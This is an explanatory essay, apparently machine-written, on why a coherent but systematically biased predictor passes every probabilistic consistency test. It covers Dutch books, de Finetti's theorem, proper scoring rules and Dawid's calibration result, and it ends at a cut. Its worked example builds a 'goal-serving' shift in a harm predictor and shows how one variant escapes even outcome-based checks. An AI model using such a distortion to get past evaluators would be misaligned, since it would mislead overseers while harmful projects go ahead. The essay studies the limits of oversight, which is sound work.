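# Why a coherent but systematically biased world model passes every consistency test

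## What coherence requires and what a consistency test can see

A consistency test checks whether a predictor's answers to logically related questions obey the laws of probability. The predictor may be a person, a statistical model or a language model. If it gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain, at least one of those numbers is wrong, and the tester can tell without waiting to see the weather.

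Consistency tests don't require known outcomes, so they are attractive where outcomes come late or never. If a predictor answers hundreds of linked questions and every answer fits with every other, the tester learns that the answers could all have come from one picture of the world, but not whether that picture resembles the actual world. The laws of probability govern how probabilities relate to one another and leave their values largely open, so a predictor whose whole picture is biased toward certain outcomes can pass every test of this kind.

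### Worlds, events and the equations a tester checks

In probability theory, a world is one complete way things could turn out, with enough detail to answer every question the tester asks. If the questions are whether it will rain tomorrow and whether the organisers will postpone the match, there are four worlds, one for each combination of answers. An event is a set of worlds. A probability distribution assigns each world a number no smaller than zero, and the numbers add up to one. The probability of an event is the sum of the numbers assigned to the worlds in which it happens.

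Suppose a predictor assigns probability 0.24 to rain and a postponed match, 0.06 to rain and a played match, 0.07 to no rain and a postponed match, and 0.63 to no rain and a played match. Its probability of rain is then 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30, and its probability of a postponement is 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31.

The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability of B supposing that A is true. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(A), provided that P(A) is above zero. For this predictor, the probability of a postponement given rain is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of rain given a postponement. It is the prior (the probability of rain before hearing of the postponement, 0.30) times the likelihood (the probability of a postponement given rain, 0.80), divided by the overall probability of a postponement, 0.31. The result, about 0.77, is the posterior,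 the probability of rain after hearing of the postponement.

The usual consistency checks are equations and inequalities of this sort:

- Negation: P(not A) = 1 − P(A).
- Inclusion: if A cannot happen without B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).
- Marginal: P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).
- Conjunction: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), so P(A and B) can never exceed P(A) or P(B).
- Total probability: P(B) = P(A) × P(B | A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A).
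- Bayes' rule: P(A | B) = P(A) × P(B | A) / P(B).

A set of probabilities is coherent if some single distribution could have produced it, whether or not that distribution is accurate. The consistency rules all follow from adding up the probabilities of possible worlds, so a predictor that works out its answers from a single distribution will satisfy every rule, whichever distribution it uses.

### How a failed check becomes a sure profit

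In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, the economists Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked language models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges. They measured returns in units of the stock's recent standard deviation, roughly the size of its ordinary daily swing. In one particularly incoherent case, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The two adjoining narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should sum to 0.8167, but they sum to 0.7833.

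A bettor can profit from this gap if the model's stated probabilities are prices for buying or selling tickets that each pay 1 if the event happens. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722, which leaves about 0.0111. If the return lands in one of the narrow ranges, the bettor collects a third on that range and owes a third on the wide range, so the payments cancel. If the return lands outside them, no ticket pays, so the bettor keeps the 0.0111 in either case.

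A set of bets like this, which loses the predictor money in every world, is a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per unit of total stake, which they find with a linear program, a standard optimisation method. They also prove that this profit equals the smallest amount ε such that changing each answer by at most ε can make the answers coherent. In the stock example, raising the answers for both narrow ranges by 0.0111 and lowering the answer for the wide one by 0.0111 makes them coherent.

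A failure of this kind shows that at least one of the three numbers is wrong, but not which one. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) makes both points precise in terms of calibration. A predictor is calibrated when events to which it gives probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. Suppose a predictor always answers 0.8 to "A?" and 0.8 to "not A?". Either answer could be calibrated on its own, since A might happen 80% of the time. But the frequencies of A and not A must sum to 1 and the answers sum to 1.6, so the two errors total at least 0.6, or 0.3 per question on average. The tester can therefore prove a substantial calibration error without looking at any outcomes, but cannot pin it on a particular question. Kato shows that for any one question, some pattern of outcomes would make it perfectly calibrated and leave all the error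 in the others, unless the question concerns something certain or impossible.

### De Finetti's theorem

In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a predictor's probabilities for any finite list of events are coherent if and only if they admit no Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by those probabilities but together guarantee a loss. Probabilities are coherent when some probability distribution fits them all.

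The proof is easier to follow geometrically. Each world makes every event on the list true or false, so it can be written as a string of ones and zeros, called its truth-value vector. In the stock example, listing the lower range, the upper range and the wide range in that order, the vector is (1, 0, 1) if the return lands in the lower range, (0, 1, 1) if it lands in the upper range and (0, 0, 0) if it lands outside both. A distribution assigns weights to the worlds, and the probabilities it implies are the weighted average of these vectors. All such averages together form the convex hull of the vectors, the shape that a tight skin around the points would enclose. Here the hull is a triangle inside a cube. A set of answers is coherent exactly when it lies in the hull, a result that Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) credit to de Finetti and prove in full in *Probabilistic coherence and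 proper scoring rules*.

The predictor assigns probability pᵢ to event i, which has truth value vᵢ in a given world. The bettor places a stake bᵢ on the event, and a negative stake is a bet against it. The bettor's profit in that world is the sum of bᵢ × (vᵢ − pᵢ) over all events.

If some distribution over the worlds fits the answers, then the average of vᵢ under that distribution is pᵢ. Each term of the bettor's profit therefore averages to zero, and so does the total. A profit that averages zero cannot be positive in every world, so there is no Dutch book.

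If instead no distribution fits, the answers form a point p outside the hull. The bettor can find the nearest point q in the hull and use the differences qᵢ − pᵢ as stakes. Because the hull is convex, every truth-value vector is at least as far from p as q is, measured in the direction from p to q. The bettor's profit in every world is therefore at least the squared distance between p and q, which is positive. In the stock example, the differences are +0.0111, +0.0111 and −0.0111. Scaled up to a total stake of one, they give the three bets described above, in which the bettor buys the two narrow ranges and sells the wide one in equal amounts.

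The theorem also shows how much freedom coherence leaves. If a tester has k yes-or-no propositions and every combination of answers is possible, there are 2ᵏ worlds. A distribution gives each world a probability, and these must sum to one, so 2ᵏ − 1 of them are free. For ten propositions, that is 1,023 free probabilities, and coherence requires only that they be non-negative and total no more than one.

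More questions make a test stricter, up to a point. In their simplest experiment, Andrews and Sarkar divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about every event that can be formed from them except the certain and the impossible one, 14 in all. Three free numbers describe any distribution over four ranges, so once the predictor has given those three, the laws of probability fix the other eleven answers, and an error in any of them would make the set inconsistent. If a tester asks only about k independent propositions, with no compounds such as "A and B", the hull fills the entire cube and any numbers between 0 and 1 will pass.

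### Why a pass cannot rule out a biased distribution

A short argument shows that no test can tell a biased distribution from an honest one if it uses only the answers and the logical relations among the questions. This includes tests that exploit patterns nobody has thought of yet.

Suppose a test that uses only a predictor's answers rejects some coherent set of them. Because the answers are coherent, some probability distribution fits them. An honest predictor whose evidence supports exactly that distribution would give the same answers, so the test would reject it too. A test that uses only the answers and raises no false alarms must therefore pass every coherent predictor, however far its probabilities are from what the evidence supports.

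The key premise is that, for any given distribution, some possible evidence could warrant it. Suppose a forecast assigns these probabilities: 0.02 to rain with a postponement, 0.28 to rain with the match played, 0.63 to a dry day with a postponement, and 0.07 to a dry day with the match played. This is a strange forecast, because it implies that the organisers nearly always play in the rain and nearly always postpone in good weather. It still passes every check on the list. The probability of a postponement is 0.65, the probability of rain given a postponement is 0.02 / 0.65, or about 0.03, and Bayes' rule gives the same figure when we start from the probability of a postponement given rain. Now suppose that the questions are about two labels on a ticket drawn from a drum, where 2 tickets in 100 carry the first combination, 28 the second, 63 the third and 7 the fourth. A predictor who knows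 the contents of the drum should give these same four probabilities. A tester who objects that matches do not work like that is correct, but is relying on knowledge of weather and sport that the answers do not contain.

A tester may decide to tolerate false alarms. It could be sensible to flag any forecaster who claims certainty about next year's stock market, because hardly anyone could have evidence for that. But this relies on a judgement about stock markets and the evidence available on them, which the tester has to supply.

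Asking about conditional probabilities does not reveal the bias either. Conditional probabilities are ratios of sums over the same worlds, so a predictor that derives them from its distribution will satisfy Bayes' rule whether or not the distribution is sensible. Rephrasing questions can expose a predictor that computes each answer afresh and is influenced by the wording, but not one that derives every answer from the same fixed distribution.

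Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a coherent forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by precisely 150%. The forecaster assigns probability 1 to every event that is true in that one world and 0 to every other event, so the forecast sits on a corner of the hull in the geometric picture. A Dutch book has to win in every world, including absurd ones. None is possible here because every bet at the forecaster's prices breaks even in the world the forecaster expects, since a ticket bought for 1 pays 1 and a ticket bought for 0 pays 0. A bettor who sells the forecaster tickets on that rise will make money in almost any realistic market, but this is not a Dutch book because the profit depends on what the market does.

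A companion paper, *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), explains what the "if and only if" in de Finetti's theorem implies for testers. Researchers often pick a handful of checks, such as negation and conjunction, and a predictor could pass those while violating an equation they left out. The Dutch-book calculation covers every implication of the probability axioms for the events in question, so if a predictor passes it, no further test of the same answers can show that it breaks the laws of probability. Andrews presents this completeness as a strength, and it is one for detecting incoherence, but it also means that once a predictor passes, there is nothing more to learn from its answers alone.

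Andrews lists as the first limitation of his proposal that coherence is not enough, and he extends the point from beliefs to choices. Economists have similar theorems showing that a set of choices satisfies certain axioms if and only if some utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), or some combination of probabilities and utilities, would explain it. A system that passes tests of these axioms behaves as though it had definite beliefs and goals, but either could be terrible. Andrews therefore offers the tests as a complement to other ways of evaluating and training a system.

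Kato finds the same limit in his work on calibration. He considers a predictor whose answers are always coherent but unrelated to the facts. An example would be a spam filter that answers 0.9 to "is this message spam?" and 0.1 to "is this message legitimate?" for every message, in an inbox where one message in ten is spam. The two answers are coherent because they always sum to one, but each is off by 0.8. Kato's method computes lower bounds on calibration error without outcome data, which he calls certificates. For any such predictor, every certificate is zero. He insists that a zero means only that the predictor is "not refuted", never that it is "calibrated".

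The certificates must be zero for any coherent set of answers, because such answers fit at least one probability distribution. If outcomes were drawn from that distribution, the predictor would be perfectly calibrated. A tester who has only the answers cannot tell whether actual outcomes are drawn that way, and so cannot count anything in the answers against the predictor.

Calibration does not guarantee coherence either. Kato describes a predictor that answers "A?" with 1 when A is true and 0 when it is false, and always answers "not A?" with ½. If A is true in half of all cases, both series of answers are calibrated. But the two answers never sum to 1, as coherence requires. They sum to 1½ when A is true and to ½ when it is false, so they are coherent only on average. A tester who wants both properties therefore has to check for both, and the check for calibration needs outcomes.

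For the same reason, a test that only compares answers with each other cannot measure this kind of bias. The reference distribution is the one an undistorted predictor would report, and a coherent distortion is a probability distribution that differs from it. The argument above applies to every coherent distortion, whether it comes from bad data, an unlucky choice of prior or a systematic pull toward particular outcomes.

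### What coherence does for accuracy

Coherence still has some value, even to someone who cares only about accuracy. The Dutch-book argument is about money, and a critic can fairly ask what losing bets has to do with having true beliefs. In response, Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, looked for a reason to be coherent that doesn't depend on betting. He proposed to measure how far a set of probabilities is from the truth and to show that incoherent probabilities are further from it than they need to be.

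The best-known measure of this kind is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with a true event coded as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. In Joyce's example, someone gives 0.6 to X and 0.2 to not X. If X is true, the score is the average of 0.4² and 0.2², which is 0.10. If X is false, it is the average of 0.6² and 0.8², which is 0.50. The coherent pair 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.09 if X is true and 0.49 if X is false, which is better by 0.01 in both cases.

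The improvement comes from the same geometry as de Finetti's theorem. The Brier score depends on the squared distance between the forecast and the truth-value vector of the actual world. Moving from a point outside the hull to the nearest point in it shortens the distance to every point in the hull, including each world's truth-value vector. The pair 0.7 and 0.3 is the point nearest to 0.6 and 0.2 on the line where the two probabilities sum to one. De Finetti gave a scoring argument as well as his betting argument, and *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, points out that he showed the two lead to the same notion of coherence.

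Predd and colleagues proved the result for a much wider family of measures, the continuous proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster minimizes their expected penalty by reporting their actual probability. Someone whose actual probability is 0.6 expects a squared-error penalty of 0.24 from reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 from reporting 0.65, so the squared rule favors the honest report. If the penalty is the absolute difference instead, they expect 0.48 from reporting 0.6 and 0.47 from reporting 0.65, so that rule is improper.

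Predd and colleagues show that, for every continuous proper rule with penalties summed over the questions, each incoherent forecast has some coherent forecast that scores strictly better in every world. They also show that if a forecast is coherent, no other forecast, coherent or not, does at least as well in every world. In *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), Joyce conceded that his earlier paper had not adequately defended this second result, and that some of the conditions he had placed on measures of accuracy lacked good justification. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the case for coherence to rules that do not simply add up a penalty for each question.

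Because the penalty is proper, no rival can do at least as well as a coherent forecast in every world. Under a distribution that fits the coherent forecast, that forecast has a lower expected penalty than any rival. A rival that did at least as well in every world would have an expected penalty no higher than the forecast's, which is a contradiction.

This argument applies equally to every coherent forecast, so the result supports coherence without favouring any particular distribution. Compare a forecaster who gives 0.9 to X and 0.1 to not X with one who gives 0.2 to X and 0.8 to not X. If X is true, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.64. If X is false, the scores are 0.81 and 0.04. Each forecaster scores better in one world, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. No rival can beat the forecaster who is certain of a 150% rise in every world either, because that forecast scores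 perfectly in the one world where the rise happens.

The theorem also does not rank every coherent forecast above every incoherent one. If X is true, the incoherent pair 0.6 and 0.2 receives a penalty of 0.10, far better than the 0.64 of the coherent forecaster who leaned the wrong way. An incoherent forecaster can always find a better coherent forecast nearby, but the guaranteed gain from moving to it may be small. In Joyce's example, the repair reduces the penalty by 0.01 whether X is true or false. If X is false, the repaired forecast still receives a penalty of 0.49, which the forecaster can reduce only by having better grounds for doubting X.

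## A predictor whose prior is shifted toward a favoured outcome

Suppose a company consults a predictor about each project it is considering. H is the hypothesis that the project will cause serious harm, and E is a warning sign, such as a bad result in a safety trial. The predictor starts with a prior for H and two likelihoods, the probability of E if the project is harmful and the probability of E if it is harmless. Every other answer follows from these three numbers.

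The reference predictor gives H a prior of 0.20 and expects a warning from 70% of harmful projects and 20% of harmless ones. The shifted predictor has the same likelihoods but a prior of 0.05. This is a goal-serving distortion, meaning that it favours some outcome or makes a preferred decision more likely, whether or not anyone intended it. Here the preferred decision is to go ahead with the project.

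| Probability of | Reference | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, before the trial | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| A warning, if the project is harmful | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A warning, if the project is harmless | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Harm and a warning | 0.14 | 0.035 |
| Harm and no warning | 0.06 | 0.015 |
| No harm and a warning | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| No harm and no warning | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| A warning, overall | 0.30 | 0.225 |
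| Harm, after a warning | 0.467 | 0.156 |
| Harm, after no warning | 0.086 | 0.019 |

A tester can now run the standard checks on both sets of answers.

| Check | Reference | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Negation: harm and no harm sum to 1 | 0.20 + 0.80 = 1 | 0.05 + 0.95 = 1 |
| Inclusion: harm with a warning is no likelier than harm | 0.14 ≤ 0.20 | 0.035 ≤ 0.05 |
| Marginal: the two ways of being harmful sum to P(H) | 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.20 | 0.035 + 0.015 = 0.05 |
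| Conjunction: prior times likelihood | 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14 | 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035 |
| Total probability: the two ways of getting a warning sum to P(E) | 0.14 + 0.16 = 0.30 | 0.035 + 0.19 = 0.225 |
| Bayes' rule: probability of harm after a warning | 0.14 / 0.30 = 0.467 | 0.035 / 0.225 = 0.156 |

Both predictors pass every check, as any predictor must if it works from a single distribution.

The two predictors lead to different decisions, however. Suppose the company blocks any project whose probability of serious harm after the trial is above 0.30. When a warning appears, the company would block the project if it used the reference predictor, which gives 0.467, but allow it if it used the shifted predictor, which gives 0.156. If the reference probabilities are right, 2,000 of 10,000 such projects will be harmful and 3,000 will produce a warning. With the reference predictor, the company blocks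 those 3,000, of which 1,400 are harmful and 1,600 are harmless. With the shifted predictor, it blocks none, and all 2,000 harmful projects go ahead.

### A careless distortion fails the same checks

Suppose someone distorts the answers by hand, lowering the prior to 0.05 and the probability of harm after a warning to 0.156, but leaving the overall probability of a warning at 0.30, perhaps because anyone can count warnings. Bayes' rule requires P(H | E) × P(E) to equal P(E | H) × P(H), since both are the probability of harm together with a warning. But the first product is 0.156 × 0.30, or about 0.047, and the second is 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.035. The total-probability check fails too, because the prior and the likelihoods imply a warning probability of 0.225, not the stated 0.30.

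A bettor can make a sure profit from these answers. The predictor will pay 0.30 for a ticket that pays 1 if there is a warning, so the bettor sells it one. The bettor then buys three bets at the predictor's other prices: a bet on a warning at 0.70 that is refunded if the project is harmless, a bet on a warning at 0.20 that is refunded if the project is harmful, and half a ticket on harm for 0.025. If the project is harmful, the half ticket pays 0.50, which offsets the difference between the first two prices. The three bets therefore cost a net 0.225 whether or not the project is harmful, and they pay 1 if there is a warning. That payment covers the ticket the bettor sold, so the bettor keeps 0.075 whatever happens.

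The tests catch this distortion because it is piecemeal. The prior and the likelihoods together determine P(E) and P(H | E), so anyone who alters a few answers without recomputing the rest will probably leave a contradiction. Changing the prior and recomputing everything leaves none. A person who alters a couple of answers to get a project approved is therefore easier to catch than a predictor whose whole distribution is shifted toward the same outcome.

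Repairing the contradiction can leave the bias in place. The simplest way to make the careless answers coherent is to lower P(E) from 0.30 to 0.225, which makes them identical to the shifted predictor's answers. But 0.30 was the only one of the three answers that matched the reference distribution. Rewarding a predictor for greater consistency could therefore lead it to replace an accurate answer with a biased one.

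### When more evidence cancels the shift

Evidence can make up for a bad prior, and working with odds makes it easiest to see how much is needed. The odds on H are P(H) divided by 1 − P(H), and each independent signal multiplies them by the ratio of its likelihood if H is true to its likelihood if H is false. The reference predictor starts at odds of 0.25 and the shifted predictor at about 0.053, so the shift divides the odds by 4.75. A warning multiplies the odds by 0.7 / 0.2, or 3.5.

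Bayes' rule adds evidence on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. The shift subtracts 1.56 from the log-odds of harm and each warning adds 1.25, so about 1.24 warnings cancel the shift. After two warnings about the same project, the shifted predictor gives a probability of harm of 0.39 and blocks it. After five, it gives 0.97, while the reference predictor gives 0.99.

Three in ten trials of a harmful project produce no warning, though, and each of these multiplies the odds by 0.3 / 0.8, or 0.375. On average, a trial of a harmful project therefore adds only 0.58 to the log-odds, so the shifted predictor needs about 2.7 trials to offset the shift in its prior.

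Statisticians call this process the washing out of the prior. It is quick here because the shift is modest. A predictor that started from one in a million would need about ten warnings to reach the reference predictor's prior, and one that started from zero would never move, since multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero. The calculation also assumes that the signals are independent once we know whether the project is harmful. Five warnings from one faulty sensor violate this assumption and provide roughly as much evidence as one.

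If the company must decide after one trial, the prior determines the decision, even though a second warning would have led to the right one.

Two predictors can also interpret the same evidence differently. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, the philosophers Nielsen and Stewart describe two polling experts watching an election with four candidates, two from each party. The first expert gives the first party a 5/12 chance of winning, and the second gives it 7/12. Both then learn who won the primaries. The first expert considers the first party's nominee its weaker candidate, while the second considers the same nominee the strongest of all four. Their probabilities for the first party move to 1/3 and 2/3, so two coherent experts disagree more after learning the same news.

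Nielsen and Stewart show that this happens exactly when the likelihood ratio is below one for the expert who started lower and above one for the expert who started higher. The same could happen with the company's projects if a predictor treats warnings as a sign of a vigilant team, and expects them from 20% of harmful projects and 30% of harmless ones. If it starts from a prior of 0.05, a warning lowers its probability of harm to 0.034, while the reference predictor's rises to 0.467. Its answers are coherent, and each further warning makes it more confident that the project is safe.

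### When outcomes expose the shift

Enough evidence about one project washes out the predictor's prior and corrects its answer, but doesn't reveal that there was an error. To expose the shift, a tester has to compare its predictions with outcomes across many projects.

If the reference distribution is right, 30% of projects produce a warning, but the shifted predictor predicts 22.5%. The log score measures this error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened, in units called nats. Lower scores are better. The shifted predictor's average score is higher than the reference predictor's by 0.3 × ln(0.30 / 0.225) + 0.7 × ln(0.70 / 0.775), or about 0.015 nats per project.

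A tester who begins with even odds between the two models multiplies the odds against the shifted one by 1.33 for every warning and by 0.90 for every project without one. Reaching odds of 20 to 1, or 3.0 nats of evidence, takes about 200 projects on average. Even after 200 projects, there is about a one in eight chance that the record favours the shifted model.

Observing harm directly in about 21 projects provides as much evidence as 200 projects do without direct observation. The reference predictor predicts harm from 20% of projects and the shifted predictor from 5%, so the shifted predictor's log loss is about 0.14 nats higher per project.

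Both methods use outcomes, so neither is a consistency test. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) describes a general way to test an honestly reported opinion. The tester chooses an event to which the opinion gives a low probability, and rejects the opinion if the event occurs. The shifted predictor gives less than a 1% chance to 60 or more warnings in 200 projects, while the reference predictor expects 60. A tester could announce in advance that the shifted predictor fails if there are 60 or more warnings.

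### A distortion that predicts the warnings perfectly

This test can detect the shifted predictor because the predictor's lower prior also lowers its forecast of warnings. A different distortion avoids detection by keeping the probability of a warning at 0.30 but giving a probability of harm of only 0.12 after a warning and 0.02 after no warning. Its prior is 0.30 × 0.12 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.05, the same as the shifted predictor's.

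These answers are coherent because they determine a full distribution: 0.036 for harm with a warning, 0.014 for harm without one, 0.264 for a warning without harm and 0.686 for neither. The implied likelihood of a warning is 0.72 for a harmful project and about 0.28 for a harmless one. This predictor gives false alarms a higher probability than the reference predictor does, and a reader of its reasoning might find that quite plausible. A project that produces a warning still goes ahead, because its probability of harm, 0.12, is well below the threshold.

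This predictor and the reference predictor both give every project a 30% chance of a warning, so they receive the same log score on every possible record of warnings. The tester therefore cannot distinguish them by counting more warnings, only by observing H, whether each project caused harm. With those outcomes, about 20 projects are enough for odds of 20 to 1.

A tester could run two trials on each project. If the trials are independent given whether the project is harmful, the reference predictor puts the share of projects with two warnings at 13.0%. The distorted predictor, using its own likelihoods and the same independence assumption, puts it at only 9.9%. The tester could then distinguish the predictors by counting the projects with two warnings, without any record of harm.

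But another distortion can also match that pattern. It can keep the reference probability of every sequence of trial results but lower the probability of harm given each sequence. For instance, it could give two warnings a probability of 0.13, as the reference predictor does, but put the probability of harm after two warnings at 0.20 instead of 0.75. This works for any number of trials. Such a predictor may have to drop the assumption that trials are independent given harm. A tester who objects needs a reason to believe that assumption, and neither the predictor's answers nor the record of warnings provides one.

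So the test depends on outcomes of H, which may take decades to appear. The company also never learns whether a blocked project would have caused harm, so its record covers only projects that went ahead. When the company relies on the distorted predictor, risky projects go ahead, and the evidence against the predictor is the harm they cause.

### Blackwell and Dubins on merging opinions

A common defence of subjective priors is that people who start with different ones will eventually agree if they see the same data. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 1962. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarises the theorem as showing that rational agents will agree given enough common data, provided they are "not too opinionated".

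If two people give probability zero to exactly the same events, each is certain that, after enough shared observations, their probabilities for every future event will differ by less than any margin chosen in advance, and will stay that close. They may disagree as much as they like about everything else. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of subjective probability theory, pointed out that when the observations are independent draws governed by an unknown parameter, this condition holds if the two priors on the parameter rule out the same values.

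The reference and shifted predictors satisfy the condition when one project goes through an endless series of independent trials. Both predictors treat harm and harmlessness as possible, and the long-run frequency of warnings will settle near 70% or near 20%, which will show whether the project is harmful.

Blackwell and Dubins illustrate a caution about their theorem with two people who know that a coin has one of two biases but give those biases different weights. As the record grows, the two come to agree about future tosses given the record, but their original, unconditional predictions for tosses far in the future never converge. A prior's influence fades only as a predictor takes in results, so in the project example, a tester who asks both predictors today about the thousandth trial, without showing them any results, will get 0.30 from one and 0.225 from the other.

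Merging can be slow. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates a sceptic who initially gives a coin about a 0.11 chance of heads and an optimist who gives it 0.89. The coin lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are within about 0.01 of each other, but the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event in the whole future sequence has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23.

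In a second simulation, QuantEcon picks the coins at random according to the sceptic's prior. After 2,000 tosses, that largest disagreement was below 0.30 in 68% of the runs. The slowest runs involved coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, because the optimist had given such coins almost no probability and needed many tosses to change that view. If one agent is instead certain that the chance of heads is 0.30 and the other is certain that it is 0.75, each rules out the other's value, and their predictions for the next toss stay 0.45 apart however many tosses they watch. Pomatto and colleagues prove that the condition is essentially necessary for merging as well as sufficient, so there is little room to weaken it.

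Nielsen and Stewart weaken the condition slightly. A rational agent must then be certain that the two opinions will either converge or polarise in the limit, but no longer has to be certain that they will converge.

The theorem covers only events that the observations can eventually settle. If the company sees warnings but never sees harm, harm is not one of those events. Suppose the predictor gives warnings their correct probability of 0.30 but gives harm after a warning a probability of only 0.12, while the reference predictor gives it 0.467. The two agree on every possible record of warnings from single trials, so they have merged on everything the theorem covers before the first observation. They also agree about what is possible, since neither gives harm a probability of zero. But they will continue to disagree about the probability of harm after a warning for as long as the company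 counts only warnings.

Pomatto and colleagues give a similar explanation for a more abstract case, in which probabilities obey the addition rule for finitely many events but not for infinitely many. Two opinions of this kind can agree on every finite record and still disagree about the infinite sequence. More data cannot settle the disagreement, because any finite record supports both opinions equally.

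They also consider a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject and chooses forecasts only to pass the test. If the tester accepts opinions of this broader kind, then for any test that honest experts can expect to pass, an ignorant forecaster can randomize their forecasts in a way that is likely to pass too, whatever the data. If the tester accepts only opinions that are guaranteed to merge with every compatible opinion, some test that honest experts can expect to pass can expose the ignorant forecaster. Even that test uses only the observed sequence, so it does not protect against a forecaster who is right about the warnings but wrong about the harm.

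### Why the predictor cannot find the bias by examining itself

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves a theorem that makes it very difficult for a coherent predictor to detect its own bias by reviewing its record.

In "The Well-Calibrated Bayesian", Dawid considers a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain for the next day and learns each outcome before making the next forecast. The forecaster derives every forecast from a single coherent distribution, conditioned on all the results so far. A tester then selects days by any rule that decides whether to include a day before that day's weather is known. The rule might pick all the days with a forecast near 30%, or all the days that follow a rainy day. Dawid proves that if the tester selects infinitely many days, the forecaster must give probability 1 to being calibrated on them, meaning that the gap between the average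 forecast and the frequency of rain shrinks to zero.

The proof treats forecast errors as winnings in a game. Each day's error is the outcome, coded 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, minus the forecast. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the game is fair, because the forecast is the expected outcome and so the expected error is always zero. Dawid divides the error on the first selected day by 1, on the second by 2, on the third by 3 and so on, and adds up the results. No error has a variance above ¼, so the variance of the running total never exceeds ¼ × (1 + ¼ + ⅑ + …), which is π²/24, or about 0.41. A standard theorem guarantees that the running total in a fair game with bounded variance converges to a finite limit with probability 1. Another standard result then implies that the plain average of the errors goes to zero.

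This proof uses only the forecaster's own probabilities, so it applies equally to the reference predictor and the shifted one. Each assigns probability one to its forecasts matching the observed frequencies. Oakes (1985) shows that the match can still fail. For any forecaster, he constructs a weather process in which the true chance of rain depends on the forecast but never equals it. Among days with the same forecast, the frequency of rain then approaches a number other than that forecast, an outcome to which the forecaster assigned probability zero.

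Dawid illustrates the problem with a forecaster who states a median for each day's maximum temperature, a value the forecaster thinks the temperature is equally likely to exceed or not. Suppose the temperature exceeds the median on 80% of days over a long period. The forecaster still gives tomorrow's temperature a 50% chance of exceeding its median, because the forecaster's distribution assigns that probability to each new day regardless of what happened before. Dawid concludes that coherent forecasters of this kind must "completely discount the possibility" of their own miscalibration, however strong the evidence.

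The shifted predictor is in the same position. It treats projects as independent, each with a 0.225 chance of a warning, so after 60 warnings in 200 projects it still gives 0.225 for the next one. Dawid's theorem requires the forecaster to learn the outcomes, so it doesn't directly cover harm that nobody observes. But the predictor also treats harm as independent across projects, so by the ordinary law of large numbers it assigns probability 1 to a long-run harm rate of 5%.

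Simulations wouldn't reveal the shift either. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, part of the documentation for the statistical programming language Stan, explains why Bayesian probabilities are always calibrated when the simulated truth comes from the model's own prior. If the shifted predictor simulates 10,000 projects from its own distribution, about 500 will be harmful and 350 of those will produce a warning, as will 1,900 of the harmless projects. Harm follows 350 of the 2,250 warnings, or 15.6%, exactly as predicted. A simulation like this is good for finding programming errors, but it assumes the prior is correct.

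Dawid argues that a coherent forecaster cannot correct a bias by recalibrating. Suppose it rains on 20% of the days for which a forecaster says 30%. The forecast of 30% already took the whole record into account, including past errors, so replacing it with 20% would mean giving two different probabilities to the same event on the same information.

A predictor can avoid this problem if it starts out uncertain about the right things. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely for the long-run frequency of some event. After r occurrences in n cases, the next forecast is (r + 1) / (n + 2). With 60 warnings in 200 projects, that is 61 / 202, or 0.302. This forecaster is as certain of its long-run calibration as the shifted predictor is, but its prior lets it learn the frequency of warnings. It could learn the frequency of harm in the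 same way if someone told it which projects caused harm.

Dawid considers his own theorem damaging to the theory of coherence. He favours a version of Cromwell's rule, the statistician Dennis Lindley's name for the principle that one should not give probability zero to something that could happen. Miscalibration could easily happen, but under the theorem, a coherent forecaster must give it probability zero. Dawid advises people to treat their own distribution as tentatively as a piece of statistical software, and to change or replace it when it disagrees with the observed outcomes. He accepts that this approach is incoherent and is not guaranteed to perform better.

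Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, accepts the theorem but not the gloomy interpretation. He finds it reasonable to believe that in the infinitely distant future he will have learned everything that can be learned about tomorrow's rain. He also doubts that any finite record should persuade a forecaster of miscalibration, because a full distribution already specifies how to respond to every possible record. He instead finds it unrealistic to assume a full distribution, since no one could list every future discovery and decide in advance how much weight to give it.

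On either view, someone other than the predictor has to notice the bias, or the predictor has to check its distribution against something outside it. A fixed statistical model, unlike a person, can't do this for itself, so the people who run it have to compare its predictions with outcomes.

### What it means to call a prior biased

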